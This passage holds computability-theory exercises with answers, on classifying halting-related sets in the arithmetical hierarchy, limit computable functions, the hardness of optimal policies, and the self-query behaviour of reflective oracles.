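2. A student writes "program e halts on only finitely many inputs" as ∃N ∀x ((∃s H(e, x, s)) → x ≤ N), moves the quantifier over s to the front to get ∃N ∀x ∃s (H(e, x, s) → x ≤ N), and concludes that three blocks of quantifiers are needed. What went wrong?
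3. Place the set of pairs of programs that halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs.
4. A limit computable function f takes only whole numbers as values. Show that the set of pairs (x, q) with f(x) > q is Δ2.
5. An agent has two actions with limit computable values. After every history, the values are either equal or at least 0.01 apart. How hard is it to compute an optimal policy?
6. A machine queries a reflective oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and outputs whatever the oracle answers. With what probability can the oracle answer 1?

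Answers:

1. The formula ∀N ∃x ∃s (x > N and H(e, x, s)) has two blocks, so the set is Π2. It is the complement of Fin, which is Σ2-complete, so it is Π2-complete.
2. A quantifier that leaves the left side of an "implies" flips, so ∃s should have become ∀s. The student's formula is true of every program, because we can choose s = 0, when no program has halted yet. The correct formula has two blocks and is Σ2.
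3. Whenever one program halts with some output, the other must eventually halt with the same output. This has the form ∀∃, so the set is Π2. It is complete because program e is in Tot exactly when "run e, then output 0" behaves like a program that always outputs 0.
4. Round each guess to the nearest whole number. Once the guesses stay within 1/3 of f(x), the rounded guess is exactly f(x) and no longer changes. Comparing it with q therefore settles on the right answer, even if f(x) equals q.
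5. It is limit computable. Choose α unless the current estimate for β is more than 0.005 higher. If the values are equal, the estimates eventually differ by less than 0.005 and the choice settles on α. If they are not equal, it settles on the better action. Ties are harmful only when a tie can look like an ever smaller difference.
6. It can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the machine outputs 1 with probability r. If r > 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, and if r < 1/2, it must always answer 0. At r = 1/2 neither condition applies. All three choices are consistent, so the definition of a reflective oracle does not determine its answers.
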